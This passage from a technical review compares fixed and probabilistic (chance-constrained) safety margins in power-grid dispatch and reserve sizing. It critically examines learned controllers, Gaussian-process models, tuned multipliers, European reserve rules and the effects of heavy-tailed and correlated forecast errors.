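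Lu and Yi also offer a version that trains a policy on sampled trajectories, without estimating transition probabilities, and then measures the violation rate on new ones. In the artificial problem, the measured rate was 12.6%, and adding an allowance for sampling error gave 12.8%, just below the 13% limit. This check works for any learned policy, but it took 602,267 trajectories, which would be about 1,650 years of operation if each trajectory were a day.

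### Neural policies for power dispatch

Unlike a table of states, a neural network can handle continuous loads and generator settings. In *DNN-based Policies for Stochastic AC OPF*, Gupta, Misra and colleagues (2021) trained a network to set the output and voltage of generators from the current loads. The network's last layer always kept these settings within their permitted ranges. Each limit on a quantity that depends on the settings, such as a line flow or the voltage at a bus without a generator, had its own chance constraint.

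During training, the algorithm adjusts a penalty weight for each chance constraint after every sample. If the accepted violation probability is 5%, a violation raises the weight by 0.95 of a step, and a sample without a violation lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These changes balance when one sample in 20 violates the limit. The algorithm thus searches for the penalty that corresponds to the chosen probability, which designers would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

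Training also requires a way to calculate which changes to the network would make violations rarer. A simple count of violations can't provide this, because reducing a flow from 103 to 102 MW on a 100 MW line leaves the count unchanged. Gupta and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth S-shaped curve. If the curve is 1 MW wide, a flow of 99 MW counts as 0.27 of a violation and a flow of 101 MW as 0.73. The training algorithm uses the full AC power-flow equations, rather than a learned model of the grid, to calculate how each generator setting affects each limit.

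The researchers trained the network on 800 load patterns for a 14-bus system and tested it on 200 others. The table gives the violation rate for whichever limit the policy broke most often.

| Accepted probability per limit | Highest measured rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | $2,180.53 |
| 10% | 8.5% | $2,180.48 |
| 15% | 16.5% | $2,180.45 |
| 20% | 17.0% | $2,180.44 |

The measured violation rates follow the targets fairly well, but 200 cases are too few to estimate them precisely. A rate of 3.5% means seven violations, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 7.1%. Accepting four times the risk reduced costs by only 0.004%, so an operator of this system would have no reason to choose a target above 5%.

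In a harder test, Gupta and colleagues doubled the range of load variation and allowed a violation probability of 10%. The full policy led to violations in 10.5% of cases. A restricted policy, which received only the total change in load and could adjust only the generators' active power, still led to violations in 26.5% of cases after 20 passes through the training data. Grid operators use a similar rule today. Training a policy under a chance constraint therefore doesn't ensure that it satisfies the constraint, because a policy with too little information may be unable to do so.

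The loads in all these tests varied uniformly within fixed bounds, so no extreme errors could occur. On networks with 69, 118 and 141 buses, the highest violation rate was at most 0.5% for a 5% target, which suggests that the limits rarely affected the dispatch there.

### A wide-margin classifier

Another approach trains a separate neural network to judge whether an action is safe. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) uses this approach in a controller that coordinates three soft open points to even out the load on the three phases of the supply. Soft open points are power-electronic devices that link parts of a local grid and control the power between them.

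Each of the three devices has a policy that proposes an action aimed at good performance. A classifier scores the three proposals jointly. If the score is positive, the devices carry out the proposals. Otherwise they use actions from a second set of policies, trained with more weight on safety. Joint scoring matters because actions that are harmless individually could together push a voltage out of its band.

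The classifier learns from simulated actions with a label y, which is +1 if all voltages stayed within their limits and −1 if any did not. For a score C, its training loss is

max(0, 1 − y·C).

This loss penalises wrong classifications and also correct ones with a score between −1 and 1. The "wide margin" is therefore a distance on the scale of the classifier's score and has no fixed relation to volts. A voltage just inside its limit gets the same label as one in the middle of the band.

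The loss also bounds the violation probability. An unsafe action with a score of zero or more has a loss of at least 1, so the share of executed actions that are unsafe but scored as safe is at most the average loss. If the average loss in operation is 0.02, such actions occur in at most 2% of steps. Hussain and colleagues extend this bound to all violations by assuming that the replacement actions never have a negative score, although the controller does not check this.

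They also present a bound on the conditional probability that an action scores at least δ given that it is unsafe. But Markov's inequality supports their formula only for the joint probability that an action is unsafe and scores at least δ. If unsafe actions are very rare but the classifier gives all of them scores of at least δ, the average loss is tiny, yet the conditional probability is 100%.

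The test used a 123-bus network with a voltage band of ±3% and a new decision every three minutes. Over eight days, or 3,840 decisions, voltages left the band in 0.05% of cases, by at most 0.4% of the nominal voltage. The average reward was 0.957, against 0.989 for an optimiser that solved the full power-flow problem given the day's loads in advance. The optimiser took 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day and sometimes found no solution, whereas the learned policies took 6 milliseconds per decision, or 11 milliseconds with the classifier.

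A rate of 0.05% corresponds to only about two violations in the eight-day test. At that rate, there would be about 90 violations a year, but two events are too few for a reliable estimate. Hussain and colleagues do not state whether the classifier was active during the test, so the result may reflect the trained policies alone.

The best competing method, a CMDP algorithm that adjusts its penalty like an industrial feedback controller, had a reward of 0.933. Its violation score was 0.076, compared with 0.006 for the new controller. This score is the total size of the violations multiplied by their average number, so the thirteenfold difference could mean that the competing method's violations were about 3.6 times as large in total and 3.6 times as frequent. During training, when controllers try out risky actions, the new method's cumulative violation score was 91% lower than that of the best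 competing safe-learning method.

The 0.05% rate is a measured result, not a design target, because the training has no parameter for an accepted violation probability. The controller estimates ten quantiles of its future reward, which could in principle be used to limit bad outcomes, but the policies train only on the average of those quantiles. An operator who needed a rate of 0.01% would have to change the weights in the training objective, retrain the controller and measure the rate again.

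### Learned models inside an optimiser

If an optimiser makes the decisions and only its model is learned, the chance constraint can stay explicit. The model then has to supply a standard deviation as well as a prediction, and both depend on the action u:

F̂(u) + k·σ(u) ≤ 100.

A Gaussian process is a common choice for such a model. It models the unknown function as random, with strongly correlated values at similar inputs, so its predictions are precise near past data and uncertain elsewhere.

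Suppose many past observations show exactly how much relief the line gets when the battery charges at 15 MW, but the operator has no data for other settings. Far from any data, the model's error has a standard deviation of 5 MW. At a charging power of u megawatts, a standard form of the Gaussian process gives the model error a variance of

5² × [1 − exp(−(u − 15)²/ℓ²)],

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. With ℓ = 10 MW, the model error has a standard deviation of 2.4 MW at 20 MW of charging and 4.7 MW at 30 MW. After adding the variance of the forecast error, the 5% margin is 6.6 MW at a command of 15 MW, 7.6 MW at 20 MW and 10.2 MW at 30 MW. If the model predicts 0.8 MW of relief per megawatt of charging, going from 20 to 30 MW lowers the predicted flow by 8 MW but frees only 5.4 MW of capacity. The optimiser therefore avoids commands with uncertain effects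 unless it needs them.

The margin also depends on the length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 30 MW, the margin at a 30 MW command falls from 10.2 to 7.6 MW. Software usually fits ℓ to the data, but observations at a single setting don't show how fast the battery's effect changes between settings. With such data, the uncertainty estimate that the optimiser relies on is mostly an assumption.

In the thesis *Data-Driven Stochastic AC-OPF using Gaussian Processes*, Mitrovic (2023) replaces the AC power-flow equations in a chance-constrained optimiser with a Gaussian process. Wind and load vary around their forecasts, so he uses approximations to carry this uncertainty through the nonlinear model. He reports better results than established sample-based methods on standard test networks. Because the computing time of an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, he also develops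 a faster version based on sparse and hybrid models.

Designers who use neural networks often train an ensemble instead, with several networks that start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. They treat the spread of the predictions as the model's uncertainty. For example, five networks might predict that a 30 MW command relieves the line by 21, 23, 24, 25 and 27 MW. The mean is 24 MW and the standard deviation is 2.2 MW. After adding the forecast error, the 5% margin is 7.5 MW.

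However, the spread of the five networks' predictions measures how much they disagree, not how wrong they are. If all five learned from data in which a neighbouring line was in service, they may agree closely when that line is out and all be wrong. Five predictions also give only a rough estimate of the spread, with a standard error of about 35% of the true value even if the predictions are independent and normally distributed. Designers can use held-out data to correct the average size of the margin, as in conformal prediction, but the correction works only for commands similar to those in the data.

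### Errors that persist

A Gaussian process or an ensemble gives one standard deviation for each prediction, and designers usually combine it with the forecast error by adding the variances. This gives the correct average violation probability if the distributions are right, but it doesn't distinguish errors that change every interval from errors that stay the same.

Suppose the controller asks for 30 MW of relief, and the estimated effect of the battery has a standard error of 10%, or 3 MW. Combined with the 4 MW forecast error, this gives a total standard deviation of 5 MW. The 5% margin is again 8.2 MW, so the controller plans a flow of 91.8 MW.

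If the battery's true effect is 15% weaker than estimated, the relief is only 25.5 MW and the flow averages 96.3 MW. The line is then overloaded whenever the forecast error exceeds 3.7 MW, which happens in about 18% of intervals. If the line needs this much relief all day, it will be overloaded in about 51 intervals, compared with about 14 at a 5% rate. About as many overloads will occur every day until someone corrects the model.

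The margin's 5% overload rate is an average over the possible values of the battery's effect, so the rate for the operator's actual battery may be higher or lower. If the estimated effect is exactly right, the line is overloaded in 2% of intervals. The rate is above 5% for 29% of the possible values and above 20% for about one in 20 of them.

Policies trained in simulation can have the same problem. Designers often give the simulator new parameters in every run to prepare a policy for an uncertain system. A policy that meets a 5% limit on average over these runs may still exceed it all year on a network with unfavourable parameters.

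A safer margin treats the two errors separately. To keep the overload rate at or below 5% for 95% of the possible effects, the operator adds the two margins instead of the variances:

1.645 × 4 + 1.645 × 3 = 11.5 MW.

With this margin, the battery that is 15% too weak causes overloads in 4% of intervals. Lu and Yi divide the uncertainty similarly in their certificates, calculating a probability over random transitions but taking the worst case over the models that fit the data.

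The additional 3.3 MW of margin need not be permanent. If the operator measures the relief in 16 intervals with independent forecast errors and updates the estimate, the standard error of the battery's effect falls from 3 MW to about 0.95 MW. The separate margins then total 8.1 MW, less than the original 8.2 MW.

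## Measured costs and violation rates of the two kinds of margin

A wider margin costs more and leads to fewer violations, whichever method produced it. On the 100 MW line, the fixed 10 MW band leads to far fewer overloads than the 6.6 MW margin of a 5% chance constraint, but a fixed 6.6 MW band would have exactly the same effect as the chance constraint. The difference in overloads therefore comes entirely from the widths and is not evidence for either method.

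A fair comparison holds either the violation rate or the cost equal. It uses the same controller with both margins, because a better policy can make up for a worse margin, and it counts violations on data not used to set the margins. Researchers usually fit the probabilistic margin to data, so they should tune the fixed one just as carefully, by trying several widths on past data and keeping the smallest that meets the target violation rate.

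The test must also be long enough. If the true violation rate is 5%, the rate measured in 1,000 independent cases has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so measured rates of 4.5% and 5.5% for two methods could easily differ by chance.

### Austrian forecast errors on a 118-bus network

Roald and colleagues compared their five multipliers on a standard 118-bus network, using real forecast errors from the Austrian grid. They calculated each error as the difference between the day-ahead forecast and the actual injection at a bus, for every hour with data. They assigned the errors from two three-month periods to different buses of the test network, which gave 2,207 errors for each of 54 buses. They then scaled the errors so that the standard deviation at each bus was 20% of the forecast load. They allowed each limit a 10% probability of being violated.

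The baseline was a plan that met the N-1 criterion for the forecast but had no margin for forecast errors. The table lists each multiplier, the margin it would produce on the 100 MW line, and the violation rate it would produce if errors were normally distributed with mean 0. The measured averages cover only the limits that constrained the plan.

| Margin for forecast errors | k at ε = 10% | On the 100 MW line, MW | Rate with normal errors | Measured rate |
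|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | Up to 80% |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 1.08 | 4.3 | 13.9% | Above 15% on some limits |
| Normal | 1.28 | 5.1 | 10% | Average below 10%, highest below 11% |
| Symmetric and unimodal | 1.49 | 6.0 | 6.8% | Average 7% |
| Unimodal | 1.86 | 7.4 | 3.2% | Average 3% |
| Only mean and variance known | 3.00 | 12.0 | 0.13% | Average 0.25% |

Costs rose with the multiplier, and the plan based only on the mean and variance was the most expensive. Roald and colleagues recommend the normal margin where operators treat ε as a guideline, and the unimodal margin where they treat it as a strict limit.

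The measured average rates are close to what normal errors would produce, except in the last row, where the rate is almost twice as high. But that rate, 0.25%, is only about five or six cases per limit, so it is weak evidence about the tail of the error distribution. The highest rate under the normal margin was less than one percentage point above the target, and that excess could also be due to chance.

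The probabilistic margins probably perform better in these results than they would in practice. Roald and colleagues computed the means and covariances from the same 2,207 errors that they used for the test, whereas an operator has to estimate them from earlier data. They also combined errors from two different seasons as if they had occurred at the same time, which removes most of the correlation between the two groups of buses. This makes the distribution of the total error on a line closer to normal than it would be in a real network.

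The baseline was also weak. With symmetric errors, a plan without a margin would violate a limit in at most half of cases, so a rate of 80% means that the errors were biased or skewed. If the errors on the 100 MW line were normal, that rate would mean that the flow averaged 3.4 MW above the forecast. The five probabilistic plans corrected for the mean error and the baseline did not, so part of the improvement came from removing a bias, which a fixed margin can also do.

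All five margins were fixed. The experiment used one covariance matrix for the whole period, so each line's margin in megawatts stayed the same in every hour, windy or calm. The experiment is good evidence about five formulas for sizing a fixed margin on each line, but it does not test a margin that varies with the weather.

### Knowing that errors have a single peak

In *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow*, Li, Jiang and Mathieu (2018) added 400 MW of forecast wind power to the 118-bus network and 2,000 MW to a 300-bus network, and set ε to 5% per limit. They fitted the margins to several thousand randomly chosen forecast errors, tested the resulting plans on another random selection, and repeated this three times.

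One of the two data sets comes from German wind farms with good forecasts. The researchers drew the errors for each site separately, so the errors were uncorrelated between sites. The other data set covers Europe and has strong correlations. Some of its forecasts were so poor that the researchers scaled the errors down by 60% and removed those that were still larger than the forecast.

The paper compared a normal margin, a margin based on the mean and variance, and a margin that also used the position of a single peak. A fourth method built an uncertainty set from sampled errors and guarded against the worst case in it. The table shows how much more each plan cost than the normal one, and then the share of test cases in which each plan violated at least one limit.

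| Network and data | Normal | Single peak | Mean and variance | Worst case over a sampled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses, German | 0%; 18.2% | +1.0%; 2.9% | +4.7%; 0.3% | +49%; 0.0% |
| 118 buses, European | 0%; 18.2% | +6.1%; 4.4% | +18%; 0.8% | +68%; 0.0% |
| 300 buses, German | 0%; 26.4% | +0.5%; 3.4% | +1.2%; 0.4% | +25%; 0.0% |
| 300 buses, European | 0%; 13.8% | +4.1%; 2.9% | +12%; 0.3% | +41%; 0.0% |

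Li and colleagues consider the normal plans too unreliable because all limits held together in less than 95% of cases. However, the 5% violation target applied to each limit separately. If each limit failed independently in 5% of cases, at least one would fail in 18.5% of cases with four limits and in 26.5% with six. The normal margins may therefore have come close to their target.

The single-peak plans broke limits far less often, at an extra cost of 0.5% to 6%. Their margins are wider, about 11 MW instead of 6.6 MW on the 100 MW line. If the peak is at the mean, a normal margin with a larger multiplier would give the same plan. So information about the peak helps an operator choose a sensible width before seeing any violations, but an operator with enough data could find the same width by trial and error.

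The worst-case plans cost 25% to 68% more than the normal ones. This is the largest cost gap between worst-case and probabilistic margins measured in these tests, but the two kinds of plan had very different violation rates. The researchers also priced each megawatt of reserve at ten times the generators' linear cost coefficient, which makes any wide margin look expensive.

Long computing times restrict the use of the single-peak method. On the 118-bus network with German data, it took eight minutes, compared with 11 seconds for the normal margin. On the 300-bus network with European data, it took three hours instead of four minutes. Li and colleagues therefore developed approximations that were much faster and still met all limits in at least 95% of cases.

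The intermediate results also show that a plan's cost is a poor guide to its safety. The exact algorithm approaches its final plan in steps, and some of the earlier plans were less than 1% cheaper than the final one but stayed within all limits in under 70% of cases.

### Tuning one multiplier

*Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (Hou and Roald, 2020) finds the multiplier by trial rather than from a formula. Its algorithm starts with a range certain to contain the right value, from 0 to the multiplier for a known mean and variance. It solves the dispatch problem with the middle value, counts violations in a large sample of errors, and discards the half of the range that cannot contain the answer. This search, called bisection, works because a larger multiplier leads to fewer violations.

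On the 100 MW line with normal errors and ε = 5%, the search range is 0 to 4.36. The midpoint, 2.18, is too cautious, with violations in 1.5% of cases. The next two values, 1.09 and 1.63, give violation rates of 13.8% and 5.1%. A few more steps lead to 1.645.

In her thesis, *Tuning-Based Algorithms for Chance-Constrained Optimization in Power Systems Applications*, Hou (2023) reports results for a 24-bus network with uncertain loads at two buses. The errors came from a mixture of two normal distributions and a uniform one. She tuned the multiplier on 10,000 errors, tested it on 100,000 new ones, and averaged the results of 20 runs.

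| Target | Multiplier | Highest rate for one limit | Rate for any limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each limit | 1.34 | 10.1% | 30.4% | 42,800 |
| 5% for each limit | 1.67 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 43,105 |
| 1% for each limit | 2.28 | 0.95% | 2.8% | 43,680 |
| 10% for all limits together | 1.86 | 3.1% | 10.0% | 43,284 |
| 5% for all limits together | 2.10 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 43,507 |
| 1% for all limits together | 2.55 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 43,924 |

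All six violation rates are very close to their targets. For the joint target, cutting the violation rate from 10% to 1% raised the cost by 1.5%. Tuning is most useful for joint constraints because they have no simple formula, and it avoids the waste of dividing ε equally among limits that are rarely at risk.

The tuned multipliers for individual limits barely differ from the normal-distribution values of 1.28, 1.64 and 2.33, so an operator who assumed normal errors would have done almost as well. This may not hold for real data, since a uniform distribution has no extreme values and the new errors came from the same mixture as the old ones.

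Repeated trials on the same sample can overfit the multiplier to that sample. Hou therefore adds a second step that checks the final plan on a separate sample. If both samples are small, she has to aim well below the target when tuning for the plan to pass. She tested this version on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses and compared it with the scenario approach and a CVaR constraint.

| Method | Samples | Cost | Violation rate on new data | Computing time |
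|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned multiplier of 3.99 | 16,106 | 701,019 | 0.03% | 77 minutes |
| Tuned multiplier of 2.39 | 36,236 | 700,894 | 1.59% | 83 minutes |
| Tuned multiplier of 2.24 | 64,420 | 700,880 | 2.51% | 103 minutes |
| Scenario approach | 7,889 | 701,030 | 0.004% | 15 minutes |
| CVaR | 7,889 | 701,006 | 0.027% | 16 minutes |

On the Polish grid, the cheapest tuned plan costs 0.02% less than the scenario approach's plan, but it violates limits about 600 times as often and takes seven times as long to compute. These figures hardly support Hou's conclusion that tuning is preferable when data are plentiful because its plans are cheaper and less conservative.

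Hou attributes the tiny cost differences to small load errors and to having few lines near their limits, and expects larger savings in more congested networks. The load errors were also uncorrelated, so they largely cancelled out across hundreds of loads. The neural dispatch policy of Gupta and colleagues had a similarly flat cost curve.

Hou also tuned the settings of solar inverters on a 13-bus local network, using measured data from 15 houses. A single multiplier was enough to meet the target for each limit separately, but not for all limits together, so she developed a method that gives each limit its own share of the permitted risk. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (2019) also tunes to a target for all limits together, by adjusting the parameters of a smooth approximation to the violation count.

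### Local voltage and air conditioners

Many solar inverters follow a droop rule, which changes their power in proportion to the difference between the measured voltage and a reference value. *Data-Driven Chance-Constrained Design of Voltage Droop Control for Distribution Networks* (Comden, Zamzam and Bernstein, 2022) uses past load and solar data to choose how strongly each inverter reacts. Its chance constraint requires only a mean, a covariance and a range for the errors. Because all three are estimates, the constraint includes a buffer, which shrinks as more data becomes available.

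Comden and colleagues report that their settings controlled voltage better on a 37-bus network than the standard IEEE guidelines. But the guidelines are a margin not tuned to that network, so a single droop setting for all inverters, chosen by trial on the same data, would be a stronger baseline. Their optimiser can widen the voltage band, at a penalty, if the inverters cannot keep the voltage within it. The stated probability then applies to the wider band.

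*Probabilistic Constraint Construction for Network-safe Load Coordination* (Jang, Ozay and Mathieu, 2023) combines both kinds of limit in a system that uses air conditioners to help balance the grid. A company broadcasts one number between −1 and 1 to all units. If the number is 0.2, each unit that is off switches on with a probability of 20%. The thermostat overrides the command if a room reaches the edge of its temperature band, so the limit on room temperature is fixed.

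The local network has a probabilistic limit. If too many air conditioners start at once, the voltage may fall too low. The company has no data on the network, so the utility simulates the next time step with many possible loads and uses bisection to find the widest range of commands that keeps the risk of low voltage below ε. It sends only this range to the company.

Because the utility estimates the risk from a finite sample, it must allow for sampling error. With 1,000 simulated cases and ε = 5%, it could accept a command with 95% confidence only if at most 38 cases had a low voltage. Jang and colleagues report a good balance between service quality and network safety compared with two other algorithms. Whether a balance is good depends on how much one values service and safety, so ranking the methods would require comparing the service each provides at the same violation rate.

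### Comparisons with learned controllers

Two 2026 comparisons involving learned controllers do not settle the choice between fixed and probabilistic margins. Hussain and colleagues compared complete controllers for soft open points, so their method's better violation score may come from its policies, classifier or training. Lu and Yi compared a chance constraint with a tightened cost budget in their 14-bus storage test, but both limits are probabilistic.

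A fair test would train the same type of policy with several fixed margins and several probabilistic ones, and plot cost against the violation rate on new data. Researchers would also have to repeat each training run, because a policy depends on its random starting point. If the cost has a standard deviation of 0.5% between runs with the same margin, they would need about 50 runs per margin for a cost difference of 0.2% to equal two standard errors. A single run of each method can't reveal differences as small as those in Hou's tests.

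### Reserve rules in Europe

Grid operators have long used both kinds of margin to decide how much reserve to hold for the whole system. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) combines them in Article 157, which covers the reserves that restore frequency to its normal value after a disturbance. These reserves must be at least as large as the reference incident, which is the largest imbalance that a single failure could cause, and must also be enough to cover the imbalances in the historical record at least 99% of the time, in each direction.

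The larger of the two requirements sets the reserve, and which one is larger depends on the system. Suppose an area's largest power station has a capacity of 1,000 MW. If normal imbalances have a standard deviation of 300 MW, covering 99% of them requires only 698 MW, so the reference incident sets the reserve and a better forecast would not reduce it. The 99% rule takes over when the standard deviation exceeds 430 MW. At 500 MW, it requires 1,163 MW.

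Coverage of 99% allows a shortfall in about 350 of the 35,040 quarter-hours in a year, in each direction. European rules are far stricter for the reserves that first stop a change in frequency. The Italian energy regulator, ARERA (2025), gives two criteria for these reserves in continental Europe: a deterministic reference incident of 3,000 MW, and a probabilistic requirement that the reserve be insufficient at most once in 20 years. A shortfall in these reserves can disconnect customers within seconds, as happened in Great Britain in 2019.

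An operator can check the 99% target against a year of data, but not the 20-year target. Twenty years without a shortfall would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one every seven years. Confirming the target from experience alone would take 60 years without a shortfall. In practice, operators have to estimate the shortfall rate from a model of outages and imbalances, so the estimate is only as reliable as that model.

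Statnett (2022), the Norwegian operator, describes a method the Nordic operators use to separate disturbances, which occur suddenly, from normal imbalances. The method divides normal imbalances into slow changes, which manually activated reserves are meant to handle, and variations within a quarter-hour. Operators can identify the largest disturbance in advance but must estimate normal imbalances from past data.

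A short record of past data reflects current conditions but contains few extreme events. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, requires regional centres to use the previous 12 months when they assess the minimum reserve for the following year. If each shortfall lasts four hours, the 350 most extreme quarter-hours in that record amount to only about 22 separate events.

ACER's *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* describes an assessment for the Nordic region based on imbalances from 2023 and 2024. It lists the reserve needed for a range of percentiles and the largest imbalance that each would leave uncovered. A planner can use these figures to see whether a percentile would leave only small imbalances uncovered or a dangerous one.

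### Reserve margins that follow the forecast

A static rule sets one reserve requirement for a long period, while a dynamic rule recalculates it as conditions change. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, by De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, presents an early trial of dynamic sizing with machine learning as a proof of concept. Elia, the Belgian grid operator, took part in the trial. Elia's explanatory note (2023) names two algorithms, k-means and k-nearest neighbours.

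Both algorithms find past periods that resemble the one ahead. K-means sorts the record into a fixed number of groups of periods with similar conditions, such as calm nights or sunny weekends. K-nearest neighbours selects the most similar periods for each forecast. The operator can then take the 99th percentile of the imbalances in those periods as the requirement.

Using more neighbours can make the requirement steadier, but they match the forecast less closely. With 500 similar periods, the 99th percentile depends on the five or six largest errors. With 100, it depends on the one or two largest, so the requirement may jump from day to day.

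In a consultation report, Elia (2023) proposed a dynamic probabilistic method, with a feedback loop, for its automatically activated reserves. Febeliec, which represents industrial energy consumers, was willing to give the mechanism the benefit of the doubt.

A reserve requirement sized to a 99% target provides 99% coverage in operation only if the operator can obtain the reserve. In its *Summer Outlook 2026*, Elia expects periods in spring and summer when it lacks enough resources that can reduce generation or increase consumption, typically at weekends when demand and wind are low and solar output is high. It expects to rely on last-resort measures during these periods. This shortage does not mean that the sizing method is wrong.

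California's grid operator uses quantile regression for some of its requirements. The method fits a function of the forecast, such as a + b × (predicted wind power), directly to the chosen percentile. For a 99% target, the fit penalises each megawatt of shortfall 99 times as heavily as each megawatt of excess. The fitted function then leaves about 1% of training cases uncovered. Coverage on new data tends to be lower, particularly if the function has many inputs and the record is short.

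To check such a requirement, an operator has to compare achieved coverage with target coverage. With 35,040 independent quarter-hours, the standard error at a 99% target is 0.05 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 98.8% would be clear evidence of a shortfall. If imbalances persist for four hours, the record contains only about 2,190 independent cases, the standard error rises to 0.2 points, and 98.8% could be due to chance. The operator also has to report the average size of the requirement, because any rule can reach 99% by requiring more reserve.

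### When a tuned fixed margin does as well

If the spread of errors on each line is constant, a tuned fixed margin is identical to a tuned probabilistic one, because Hou's multiplier times a constant σ is a fixed number of megawatts. A probabilistic method still has the advantage of finding a suitable margin for every line at once. A line with σ = 2 MW needs a margin of 3.3 MW, while a line with σ = 4 MW needs 6.6 MW. A common margin would either waste 3.3 MW on the first line or be too small for the second. If there are only a few lines, an engineer can also tune each one by hand.

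When the spread changes, a fixed margin and one proportional to σ can still have the same cost and violation rate. In the earlier example, σ was 8 MW in windy intervals and 3.3 MW in calm ones, and a fixed margin of 6.2 MW gave an overall violation rate of 5%. A margin of 1.645σ, which is 13.2 MW in windy intervals and 5.4 MW in calm ones, has the same overall rate and also averages 6.2 MW. The two margins therefore cost the same if the line is always full and every megawatt has the same value.

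The two margins differ in the size and timing of violations. The fixed margin leads to overloads in 22% of windy intervals, and its mean overload, counting intervals without one as zero, is 0.13 MW, compared with 0.08 MW for the varying margin. To limit overloads to 5% of windy intervals as well, an operator would need a fixed margin of 13.2 MW at all times, which is on average 7 MW more than the varying margin.

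However, this extra cost arises only if the line is also full in calm weather. An export line from wind farms usually has spare capacity then, so a wide margin costs nothing. A fixed margin of 13.2 MW, tuned only on windy intervals, would perform as well there as the varying one, but it would be a poor choice for a line that is also congested on calm winter evenings.

A fixed margin is also sufficient where extra safety adds little cost. In Hou's Polish example, using a multiplier of 3.99 instead of 2.24 raised costs by only 0.02%, so an operator could choose a wide margin without calculating its exact width.

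## Heavy tails, correlated errors and rare events

Hou's tuned multipliers met their targets almost exactly, but the strictest target was a 1% violation rate, and the errors used for testing came from the same distribution as those used for tuning. Operators often need violation rates much lower than 1%. The margin then depends mainly on how often very large errors occur and whether errors at different sites occur together, and records of ordinary operation contain little information about either.

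### How tails change the violation rate

An error distribution has heavy tails if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. With normal errors and σ = 4 MW, the 100 MW line needs a margin of 12.4 MW to keep overloads to 0.1% of intervals. If the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same σ, the same margin allows overloads in 0.6% of intervals.

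The table shows how often the line would be overloaded with the normal margin for each target. In the fourth column, the errors have exponential tails, so the frequency of errors above a given size halves with every additional 2 MW. In the last column, the total error is the sum of 25 independent errors of this kind. The standard deviation of the total is 4 MW throughout.

| Target | Normal margin, MW | Student's t, ν = 4 | Exponential tails | Sum of 25 errors with exponential tails |
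|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of intervals | 6.6 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1% of intervals | 9.3 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% of intervals | 12.4 | 0.60% | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| One interval a year | 17.1 | About 200 a year | About 120 a year | About 3 a year |

An operator would find no problem by checking the normal margin at the 5% target under any of these distributions, but at a target of one violation a year, the assumption of normality could be wrong by a factor of 200.

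When many independent errors add up, the centre of the total's distribution becomes close to normal sooner than the tails do. A total error of 7 MW usually consists of many small errors in the same direction, so the exact shape of each source's distribution hardly matters. A total of 17 MW is more likely to include one or two very large errors, whose frequency depends on the tail of each source's distribution. If the farms' errors follow Student's t distribution, the far tail of the sum never becomes normal. A large enough total error then nearly always comes from a single farm, so it is about 25 times as likely as an error of that size at any particular farm.

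### What studies of forecast errors find

Wind forecast errors on real grids can be further from normal than this sum. *Grid-scale Fluctuations and Forecast Error in Wind Power* (2015) found that the instantaneous forecast error for a whole grid had exponential tails, which fall more slowly than those of a normal distribution. Summing many independent errors would have largely smoothed out such tails, so probably either individual farms' errors were correlated or their spread changed with the weather.

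*Stochastic Real-time Power Dispatch with Large-scale Wind Power Integration* (2019) reviews earlier work in which the normal, Weibull and beta distributions all fitted operational wind errors poorly. One study it cites found that a Cauchy distribution fitted better than any of them in every case. But a Cauchy distribution has no finite standard deviation, so the formula m = kσ does not apply. A Cauchy distribution with the same quartiles as the normal errors on the 100 MW line would require a margin of 17 MW at ε = 5% and 859 MW at 0.1%, and no error on this line could be as large as 859 MW. The distribution that best fits most of the errors can therefore be useless for calculating a margin at a small ε.

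*Probabilistic Spatiotemporal Modeling of Day-Ahead Wind Power Generation with Input-Warped Gaussian Processes* (2024) found day-ahead errors that were closer to normal. They were roughly symmetric, with a slight positive skew at about 87% of locations. Error here is actual minus forecast output, so the longer tail is on the side that overloads an export line. Even moderate skew matters at small ε. If the line's errors followed a gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.4, margins that assume a normal distribution and allow overloads in 5% and 0.1% of intervals would lead to overloads in 6.0% and 0.37%.

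Physical limits cause some of the skew in forecast errors. When the wind forecast is close to zero, the actual output can only be about the same or higher. Solar errors are skewed the other way when the forecast is for a clear sky, because clouds can only reduce the output.

Hodge, Lew and Milligan of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory point out that studies of load also often assume normally distributed errors. *GLASSO Model for Electric Load and Wind Power* (2021) checks each series of load and wind errors for heavy tails and models any heavy tails separately. It supports this approach with two examples, including a day in December 2018 when one region's load forecast was too low. The examples illustrate the danger of ignoring heavy tails but do not measure how often a normal model would fail.

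Researchers can also remove the tail before they test a method. Li and colleagues scaled down and filtered European data that originally contained errors of up to 5,300% of the forecast, though some of these percentages may be so large only because the forecast was close to zero. The violation rates they report are therefore weak evidence of how well the margins would work when a forecast is badly wrong.

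Heavy tails can also result from pooling different conditions. In the earlier example, σ was 8 MW in the windy 10% of intervals and 3.3 MW in the rest, or about 4 MW overall. Even if the errors are normal in both conditions, the 12.4 MW margin leads to overloads in 0.6% of intervals, nearly all of them windy. This is the same rate as with Student's t distribution, but the operator can reduce it to 0.1% by calculating σ separately for each condition.

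*A Conditional Model of Wind Power Forecast Errors* (Wang, Shen and Liu, 2017) uses a mixture of normal distributions to derive a separate error distribution for each forecast value at several wind farms. Even then, the distributions were not normal, and the farms' errors still depended on each other. Calculating the spread for each forecast is a sensible first step, but the operator may still need a larger multiplier or an ambiguity set.

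### Correlated errors

The 4 MW standard deviation assumes that the 25 farms err independently. If each farm's error has a standard deviation of s and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the total for n farms has a standard deviation of

σ = s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

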